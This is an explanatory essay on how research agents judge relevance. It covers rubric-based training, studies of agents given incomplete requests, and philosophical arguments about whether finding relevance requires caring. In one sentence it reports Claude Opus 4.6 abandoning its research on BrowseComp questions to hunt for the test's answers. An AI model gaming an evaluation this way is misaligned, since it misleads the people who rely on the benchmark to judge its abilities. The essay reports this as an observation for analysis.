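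In December 2026, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, which has half as many parameters as its predecessor. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (Wiggers, 2026) reports that it set the best results among open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks without distillation (training on a larger model's output). Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments, using a framework that generates the environments and the search tasks. The first DR Tulu learned partly from questions people had actually asked. Automatic generation makes training data cheaper, but it leaves the choice of tasks, and therefore part of the standard of relevance, to the framework and its designers. Another agent, QUEST, also learned from synthetic tasks. *HyWe* (2026) reports that QUEST's rewards for both factual questions and open-ended research came from criteria arranged in trees.

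### When a model writes the criteria

If GPT-4.1 determines what a good report on heat pumps contains, the standard of relevance comes from a model other than the agent in training. One could therefore say that the agent learns a stronger model's standard, as Self-RAG learned GPT-4's, rather than setting its own.

Shao and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, write the new criteria during training and grade the reports. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did both jobs and 53.9 before training with rubrics. So most of the improvement at that stage didn't depend on a stronger judge, probably because comparing reports is easier than writing one. The rubric writer compares several attempts side by side, so it can identify that one mentions noise and the others don't.

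This is the closest any system described so far has come to supplying its own standard, because the agent's starting model wrote the criteria added during training. However, about 4,000 of the training requests came with criteria from elsewhere. The designers also decided what the criteria were for. They prompted the model to look for strengths and weaknesses in answers to users' questions, and they added separate rewards for format, use of search and citations. The judge was a fixed copy of the starting model, so the agent could not change its standard as it learned. None of this required the model to have a goal beyond those the designers had given it.

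The rubric and the reports can miss the same thing, because new criteria come largely from what the attempts have found. If neither the first search nor any attempt turns up the rules for rented homes, and the model writing the rubric doesn't think of them, the rubric will have no criterion for them. Every report could then score well and still be useless to the landlord. A report with a high score may also do poorly by other standards. Shao and colleagues found that higher rewards in training did not always lead to higher scores on the benchmarks.

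### What agents do with an incomplete request

Benchmarks for research agents mostly use carefully worded requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what happens when the wording is less complete. They collected two weeks of conversations between DR Tulu and three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher read an answer and then reworded the request. In 176 of these, the final version added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Some lacked more than one of these.

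The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from requests in three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. For example, the model replaced the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". This produced 886 requests missing every applicable kind of detail, and others missing only one kind. The rewritten requests were fairly realistic, since another model asked to tell them from requests people had typed was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another.

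DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 (with the same tools as DR Tulu) answered both the complete and the incomplete requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the reports against the rubrics for the complete request. The scores on incomplete requests therefore measure how well an agent met the original need when the request stated only part of it.

Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered the scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks. Removing preferences usually lowered them less, and removing all the details lowered them most. Citation accuracy hardly changed. With all the details removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them rose by 0.5 percentage points for DR Tulu and fell by 2.1 for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer a question the user didn't have, and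 checking its citations would not reveal this.

The agents seldom asked what the user meant. For all three, the most common response was to answer with no sign of noticing that the request was incomplete. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. The prompt didn't include a warning that requests might be incomplete, and adding one might have made them ask more often. The study left out commercial research products, which may be better at asking, because they don't reveal enough of their searches for this kind of analysis.

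Stating an assumption did little to protect the user. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly larger gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. A stated assumption at least lets the landlord see on the first page that the report was written for someone who lives in the house.

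The researchers traced each word of the agents' search queries to the user's request, an earlier query, a retrieved document, or none of these. When requests were incomplete, a smaller share of the words came from the request, and in most cases a larger share came from none of the three sources. Some of this shift is automatic, because a shorter request has fewer words to copy. But the agents didn't make up the difference by taking more words from retrieved documents, and two of them took significantly fewer when all the details were missing. The extra words most plausibly came from what the models learned in training, so training probably supplied part of the standard of relevance that the user left out.

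The agents also switched between aspects of the subject more often, narrowed their searches less, and found more documents they hadn't retrieved before. Those new documents could mislead a controller that treats them as a sign of progress, like the one Soudani and colleagues built, because an agent can keep finding new pages about heat pumps without having identified what the user wants.

DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch did better than GPT-5.4 on the complete requests, but their scores generally dropped more when details were missing. This shows that scores on carefully worded requests overstate how much these agents can help people who don't yet know the right words. It doesn't prove that training for research makes a model worse at guessing, because a higher score has more room to drop.

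### Do the graders agree with the users?

Rubric scores matter to users only if the graders value what users value, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Wen and colleagues used a language model as the judge and did not ask the three junior researchers to grade the reports. In a separate test of DR Tulu, medical experts helped prepare 47 questions about genetic diseases and identified the facts that a good answer should include. This is closer to a user's own judgment, but the experts knew in advance what they were looking for, unlike most people who request a report.

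Ai2's *Contextualized Evaluations* project reported in July 2025 that adding context to vague requests changed the ranking of the models. Without that context, judges presumably imagine their own reader, as TREC's assessors were told to do when they imagined writing a report. A developer who picks the model that ranks highest without context may be picking the wrong one for landlords.

The rubrics can still show what reports leave out. On *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of professional research, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.5 for overall coverage, Perplexity's system 46.1 and Qwen's 35.2. All three scored 9 to 14 points lower on breadth than on depth, which suggests they were more likely to miss a topic than to treat it too briefly. A homeowner would find a missing section on insulation harder to notice than a short one.

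These are professional tasks. *LifeSearch* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for research agents use academic or synthetic tasks, and that everyday life and work remain underexplored. There are few tested criteria for requests like a homeowner's question about heating.

### Finding out what one wants to know

All the methods so far assume that the user has a need and that the system has to discover it. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) questions this assumption in response to Google's proposals for systems that would answer questions as an expert would. In one example, a person who has hiked Mount Adams asks how to prepare differently for Mount Fuji, and the system works out what matters and answers directly, which saves them several searches.

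Shah and Bender argue that those searches are valuable in themselves. They accept that some questions, such as the height of Mount Fuji, need only a quick lookup. But people also search in order to learn about a subject or investigate it, and people who explore in this way are often unfamiliar with the field and unsure how to reach their goals. Reducing their contact with the sources makes it harder for them to check information, to become better at finding it, and to come across something useful by chance. (Shah and Bender also argue that language models have no access to meaning, but this part of their case doesn't depend on that.)

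Belkin and Bates observed that needs change during a search. The homeowner might begin by comparing pumps, read that a draughty house needs a larger one, and realise that the better question is whether to insulate the loft first. If an agent does the reading instead, it may mention insulation in one line of a long report on pumps. The homeowner would then have an answer about pumps but might never consider whether to insulate first. On this view, delegation can leave the agent without a standard of relevance and also stop the user from forming one.

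The conversations Wen and colleagues collected give this some support. The researchers in those conversations reworded their requests after reading an answer, and Wen and colleagues describe the added details as information the researchers had at first omitted. Some of it may instead have been information they didn't yet have. A junior researcher, for example, could easily have picked up a technical term from the first report. The data can't separate the two possibilities, but if people often learned the details from the reports, this supports Shah and Bender's account of how needs form and weakens their objection to delegation, since reading a report helped these people find out what to ask next.

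A second reply is that users can intervene before the report is finished. According to The Decoder's early 2026 article *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*, users can watch a search as it runs, interrupt it with questions, add sources and restrict it to particular websites. A homeowner who sees the agent reading about insulation could tell it to find out more.

This only partly answers the objection. The homeowner has to be watching at the right moment and recognise from a progress display that insulation matters, which is what reading the page would have taught them. Reading more of the pages would help them steer, but the agent would then save them less work. Steering probably helps most when the user already knows the subject. An engineer would see at once that the agent was using the wrong tables. For a beginner, a short first report followed by a second request may work better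 than supervising a long search, and wastes less effort if the first report goes in the wrong direction.

### How much can an agent work out for itself?

Research agents can do more with an open-ended request than apply a fixed list. DR Tulu chose tools to suit the subject without being told which kind of source each question needed. It used its search engine for scientific papers 90% of the time on questions about scientific literature, and web search and browsing about 55% of the time on a more general set of questions. In training, GPT-4.1 also wrote new criteria in response to what the searches found.

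But these abilities concern kinds of questions more than the people asking them. The landlord and the homeowner send the same words, so an agent that chooses sources by subject will treat them alike. The new criteria also came from a separate process that ended with training. When someone requests a report from the finished agent, no one writes a rubric for that person, so the agent has only the habits it learned from earlier rubrics.

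Wen and colleagues propose that agents should learn to distinguish what they can find by searching from what only the user can tell them. An agent can look up the price of a heat pump, but it can't find out from the open web whether this user has a tenant. An agent that searched for the first and asked about the second would be handling open-ended requests competently, even though the standard would still come from the user. The three agents in the study did not do this reliably, and mostly filled in both kinds of gap themselves.

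A harder test would use a request in which the user asks the wrong question. Suppose the user has said that the loft has no insulation, and the agent finds that the house would therefore need a much larger pump. A capable agent would put that at the front of the report, or stop and ask whether the user would consider insulating first, although neither the request nor a typical report on heat pumps calls for it. The agent would be serving what the user presumably wants, a warm house at a reasonable cost, instead of the narrower aim of describing pumps. Good rubric scores can't establish that an agent would do this, because a report could meet every criterion about pumps without raising the insulation problem.

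## Does judging relevance require caring about something?

A friend who knew about heating would tell the homeowner to insulate the loft before buying a heat pump, partly because the friend would be sorry to see the money wasted. A research agent would not be sorry, and several philosophers and scientists think this limits what it can do, because nothing can judge relevance unless it cares about something.

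### An argument from staying alive

Jaeger and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. It has five steps.

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where indefinitely many things might matter, the signs are scarce and ambiguous, and few problems come well defined.
2. Before an organism can solve a problem by any method, it has to turn its situation into a well-defined problem by picking out the features that matter.
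3. A feature matters because it helps or hinders a goal, so picking out what matters requires goals of one's own.
4. Goals of one's own arise only in a system that has to keep itself going or die.
5. Algorithms work only within problems that someone has already defined, and they get their purposes from people.

They conclude that an algorithm can imitate parts of this process but can never find out for itself what is relevant.

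Jaeger and colleagues argue that a program can't rely on rules of thumb alone to pick out what matters, because each rule suits only certain kinds of situation and the program has to recognise which kind it is in before it can choose a rule. To do that, it must already have picked out the features that matter.

The claim about where goals come from rests on biology. A living cell makes enzymes that speed up the reactions supplying materials for more enzymes. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, which gives the cell a minimal standard of good and bad. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. A candle flame also lasts only as long as its fuel, but it does not build its own parts.

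Caring in this sense requires something to lose, which a bacterium has and a search engine lacks. It does not require feelings. Jaeger and colleagues stress that a bacterium swims towards sugar without intending to or being aware of it.

### Older complaints about machines

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He discusses a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later offers peace, the snake refuses, because neither will ever forget what he has lost. Haugeland thought a reader to whom nothing mattered could not understand such a story.

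Hubert Dreyfus made a related point about action in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). The philosopher Martin Heidegger had argued that people mostly encounter things as already meaningful, such as a hammer as something to hammer with. Partly in this spirit, some researchers had built robots that responded directly to their surroundings without consulting a stored description of the world. Dreyfus objected that these robots responded to a fixed set of features, so a change of context could not change what was significant to them. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain, in which a smell becomes significant through the rabbit's hunger and its past success in finding food. He concluded that for a machine to find the same things significant as people do, it would need a model of a body like ours, with its needs, pleasures and pains.

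In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards were more open to computational explanations. They argued that no theory could say what makes things relevant in general, because relevant things have no common property, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. But natural selection explains fitness without listing fit traits, and a theory could similarly explain how a mind keeps finding what is relevant. In their account, the mind does this through opposed tendencies that correct each other, such as exploiting what it has found and exploring elsewhere. A search agent faces the same choice when it decides whether to follow up a lead or try a new angle.

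Vervaeke also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which criticises this earlier account for taking goals for granted and for treating assigning relevance as an algorithmic process. The earlier account still shows that someone can deny that any formula defines relevance and yet think a program might find what is relevant.

### Three claims about caring

These arguments tend to combine three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

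| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Standards of relevance originate with creatures that care | Tracing a standard back to its source |
| Only a system that cares has anything relevant to it | An account of what it takes for things to go well or badly for a system |
| Only a system that cares can do well on open-ended tasks | Giving open-ended tasks to systems that don't care |

Search systems provide little evidence about where standards of relevance come from. People typed the queries, judged the documents, clicked the links and wrote the texts that language models learn from. That fits the claim that standards come from creatures that care, but we would expect the same of products that companies build for people even if the claim were false.

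A search system's success also cannot show whether anything is relevant to the system itself. If an agent finds a page on mushroom poisoning for someone who may be dying of it, the page is relevant to that person, but the agent would have returned the same page whether or not the outcome mattered to it.

Success does bear on the claim about performance, which is the claim the five-step argument supports least well. The argument's weak step is from "a feature matters because it helps or hinders a goal" to "picking out what matters requires goals of one's own". What matters to a bacterium depends on the bacterium's own goal, but a system can pick out what matters to a homeowner by using the homeowner's goal, if it has enough information about that goal.

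Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm will ever capture the whole process of finding what is relevant. They also compare this conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even if they are right, an algorithm could still find nearly every page the homeowner needs, just as mathematicians prove a great many theorems within systems that Gödel showed to be incomplete.

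Johannes Jaeger makes a bolder claim in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which he wrote alone. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, but he thinks formal methods can capture only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. In his view, they cannot cope with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, use common sense, set and adjust goals, or find new ways to represent what they have learned. One of his reasons is that an algorithm cannot switch frames, since its instructions, data and computing environment are the only frame it has. Even a language model has the fixed task of completing text.

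That is true, but completing text is such a broad task that it excludes very little. It includes answering questions about mushrooms, architects and heat pumps, and deciding to drop one approach and try another. When Claude Opus 4.6 stopped researching two BrowseComp questions and looked for the test's answers instead, it was still completing text, but it had switched problems.

One can also accept that language models have no goals of their own without expecting them to do badly. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) judge language models by the standards of the same biological tradition and find that they are not autonomous agents. A model does not produce itself, generates no norms or goals of its own, and does not itself start and sustain its exchanges with people. But they also recall that critics of AI had expected open conversation to remain beyond machines, because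 it seemed to depend on a common sense rooted in the body. Language models now hold such conversations and can explain jokes. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore describe them as able to carry out tasks that have the structure of a purpose, although the models have no purpose themselves.

### Standards from a history of selection

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system's own standards of right and wrong come from its need to survive. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) traces such standards to history instead. On her account, the function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping by earlier hearts explains why there are hearts today. A heart that stops pumping is failing at that function, even though hearts don't feel or want anything.

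Fred Dretske applied similar reasoning to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. It then avoids butterflies with that wing pattern because the pattern accompanied poison. If it later refuses a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, it makes a mistake by a standard that comes from its own past.

Training is arguably such a history. Search-R1 tends to search for a missing name because queries like that led to rewarded answers. So a query that ignores the question is a mistake by the standard of the model's training, not only in a reader's opinion. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes taste as a substitute for natural selection, since it makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill the animal. He regards reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and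 error of natural selection.

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on selection, attributing the bacterium's ability to tell sugar from toxins to trial and error over countless generations. If such a history is enough for the bacterium, they need to explain why it is not enough for a search agent. They would say that selection favoured the bacterium's own survival, whereas developers decide what training favours. Heylighen accepts this difference and says that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

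The difference does matter to whether anything is relevant to the agent itself. Vomiting was bad for the jay, while a reward of 0 is not bad for Search-R1 in any obvious way. But the difference is no reason to expect the agent to be worse at finding what is relevant to people. If anything, training a system to be useful to people is a more direct way to make it good at this than selecting it for its own survival.

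A harder problem for this reply is saying exactly what a history selected for. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which around ponds are mostly flies. Snapping could be for catching flies or for catching small dark moving things, and the frog's history fits both. Millikan answers that frogs survived because they ate food, so snapping is for catching food.

Search-R1's behaviors survived training because they produced answers that matched the stored ones, whether or not those answers were true. By Millikan's reasoning, the behaviors are therefore for producing the accepted answer. A selection history can supply a standard without any feeling, but it may not be the standard that the user or even the developer intended.

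### Could a machine have something to lose?

Another reply accepts that relevance depends on having something to lose, but denies that only biological organisms can have something to lose. The biological tradition behind the five-step argument includes enactivism, the view that minds arise from what organisms do to maintain themselves in their surroundings. Philosophers often contrast enactivism with functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays, so that very different materials can realise the same state.

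Mendes Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad* that the opposition is mistaken. According to the enactivists he defends, a thing is alive because it has a circular organisation in which its parts keep producing one another. An organisation is not a material, so something made of silicon could in principle have it. It would then be alive and have a mind in the same minimal sense as a bacterium does. On this view, goals may well require self-maintenance, but artificial minds are still possible.

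Jaeger would not find this very threatening, since he predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He objects to algorithms because engineers design computers to keep software separate from hardware, while in organisms the two are inseparable. Mendes Gonçalves also disagrees with him here and argues that enactivism is compatible with a modest enough account of computation.

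On either position, today's search agents have nothing to lose. Heylighen points out that if the power fails in a data centre, the program stops, and that the hardware and staff keep the electricity flowing. The power supply plays no part in the program's decisions.

Mendes Gonçalves also counts a person and the notebook they think with as one self-maintaining system, because reading, writing and remembering sustain one another, even though no skin or membrane surrounds the two. The system still depends on the person's living cells. By the same reasoning, a homeowner and a search engine might together form a system that has something to lose. This is plausible when the person reads each result and writes the next query, but much less so when they type one sentence and come back when the report is finished.

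### The bored librarian

A simpler reply is that one can judge relevance by someone else's goal. A librarian who doesn't care about railway signalling can still find the right book for a reader who wants a history of it, because the reader's interest supplies the goal.

The obvious reply is that she cares about plenty of other things, which might help her in two ways. She wants to do her job properly, which gives her a reason to make the effort. She has also wanted things herself, which helps her guess what the reader will find useful.

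A search agent does not need the first kind of help, a reason to make an effort, because the software around it keeps it running. In fact, many of the agents in the stopping experiments searched for too long.

The second kind is more important, and we can test how much it contributes by imagining that the librarian lacks the relevant concern. A few people are born unable to feel pain. A librarian with this condition could still help a reader compare painkillers. She would have learned from books and other people, rather than from experience, that someone in pain wants to know how quickly a drug works, how long it lasts, and whether it is safe with their other medicines.

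Language models learn from an enormous amount of this kind of testimony. Heylighen argues that people's values show in what they write, so a model that learns to continue their texts also learns what they consider important. He thinks this is how language models avoid the frame problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 to the power of 2,000 possible 500-word answers, far too many to evaluate one by one. The model instead picks continuations that were plausible in similar contexts, and what people cared about helped determine which continuations were plausible.

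The painkiller example does not refute the rejoinder, because the librarian, who has never been in pain, may infer what it is like from having been hungry, frightened and embarrassed. No example with a human librarian can rule this out, because every librarian cares about something. Search agents are a better test because they apparently have no concerns to draw on.

Search agents so far pass only part of this test. They find obscure facts to answer questions they have no stake in. But when Wen and colleagues gave agents incomplete requests, the agents mostly answered without detecting that information was missing. A good librarian asked about heat pumps, by contrast, would find out whether the reader owned or rented the house.

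Librarians don't rely on sympathy alone for this, however. They learn the reference interview, a technique for questioning readers, who often begin by asking for something other than what they need. If people have to learn to ask such questions, agents may fail to ask them because nobody has trained them to. Developers could test this by training an agent to interview its users. The rejoinder would gain support if the agent then asked as many questions as a librarian but kept missing the ones that mattered to the user.

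### Ten facts about a city

Shoko Oka tried to test language models directly on the problem of relevance in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025). In her prompt, the model is a city guide, and a visitor wants to go to the library. The prompt lists ten facts about the city, including an old café, a broken-down car, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. Oka then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

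The second stage is the better part of the design because it requires the model to revise its earlier judgment. The café and the delayed trains hardly matter to someone walking to the library, but both matter once the circumstances change.

Oka ran the prompt five times on each model and scored the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while the small open models averaged between 0 and 28. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, although Oka hid the models' names. She acknowledges that human graders would have to confirm the scores.

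Even with perfect grading, the results would show only that models can sort facts they are given. A real city has countless facts, but Oka chose ten, told the models that some might matter, and asked which did. In the terms of Jaeger and colleagues, the prompt had already turned a large world into a small one. Dennett's first robot had the bomb's position in memory, but nothing prompted it to consider whether the position mattered.

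The list also omits whether the library is open, which a human guide might well think of. A more demanding test would give the model a search tool, the name of a real city and the visitor's request, on a day when the library was closed. The model would have to think of checking the opening hours without any hint that they mattered. Search agents face this kind of task whenever a request doesn't mention something important. Even so, a successful agent might only have learned that people often check opening hours, so testers would also need situations where the usual checks are not enough.

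### Predictions about unfamiliar searches

Both sides expect agents to do worse in unfamiliar conditions. Heylighen, who thinks language models have largely escaped the frame problem, says only that they can handle most common situations that people have written about. The two sides are likely to disagree about how agents get worse and what would help.

| Condition | If open-ended search requires caring | If it requires only information and practice |
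|---|---|---|
| People have written little about the situation | Agents fail suddenly, by treating it as a familiar problem that it isn't | Agents get worse gradually, as people new to a subject do |
| Developers train agents on more varied tasks | Agents improve mainly on tasks like those in training | The improvement carries over to new kinds of task |
| The user tells the agent more about their life | It helps little, because the agent can't tell which details matter | It helps a great deal |

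The evidence is mixed. Search-R1 also improved on five sets of questions it had not trained on, but all the questions had short answers. When Ai2 trained an agent only on scientific reports, its scores on other kinds of report hardly changed, as the view that caring is necessary would predict. GLM 5.1 also failed in the predicted way when it settled on Uttarakhand and explained away every clue that didn't fit. But Kimi K2.6 answered the same question correctly, and neither model has anything to lose, so a lack of caring can't explain why one failed and the other didn't.

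If Jaeger and colleagues described every success by an agent as imitation, however well agents performed, their claim would no longer be about performance, only about what it takes for something to be relevant to the system itself. To keep the stronger claim about performance, they would have to name in advance a kind of search that people can do but no algorithm will be able to do, however much training it has. Similarly, their opponents can't blame every failure on too little training without saying how much would be enough.

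An experiment could compare search agents with residents of a village and strangers from another region. Suppose the village has just lost its only bus service, and a resident asks how to get to a hospital appointment. All three groups could research the question with the same tools, and other residents could grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The residents would probably do best, because they share the problem and know the village. Comparing the strangers with the agents would tell us more, since neither group knows the village but the strangers have missed buses and worried about their health. If caring is necessary, the strangers should do clearly better than the agents, even after both read the same detailed description of the village and the person asking. If information is enough, the description should bring both groups closer to the residents, and the agents should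 do about as well as the strangers.
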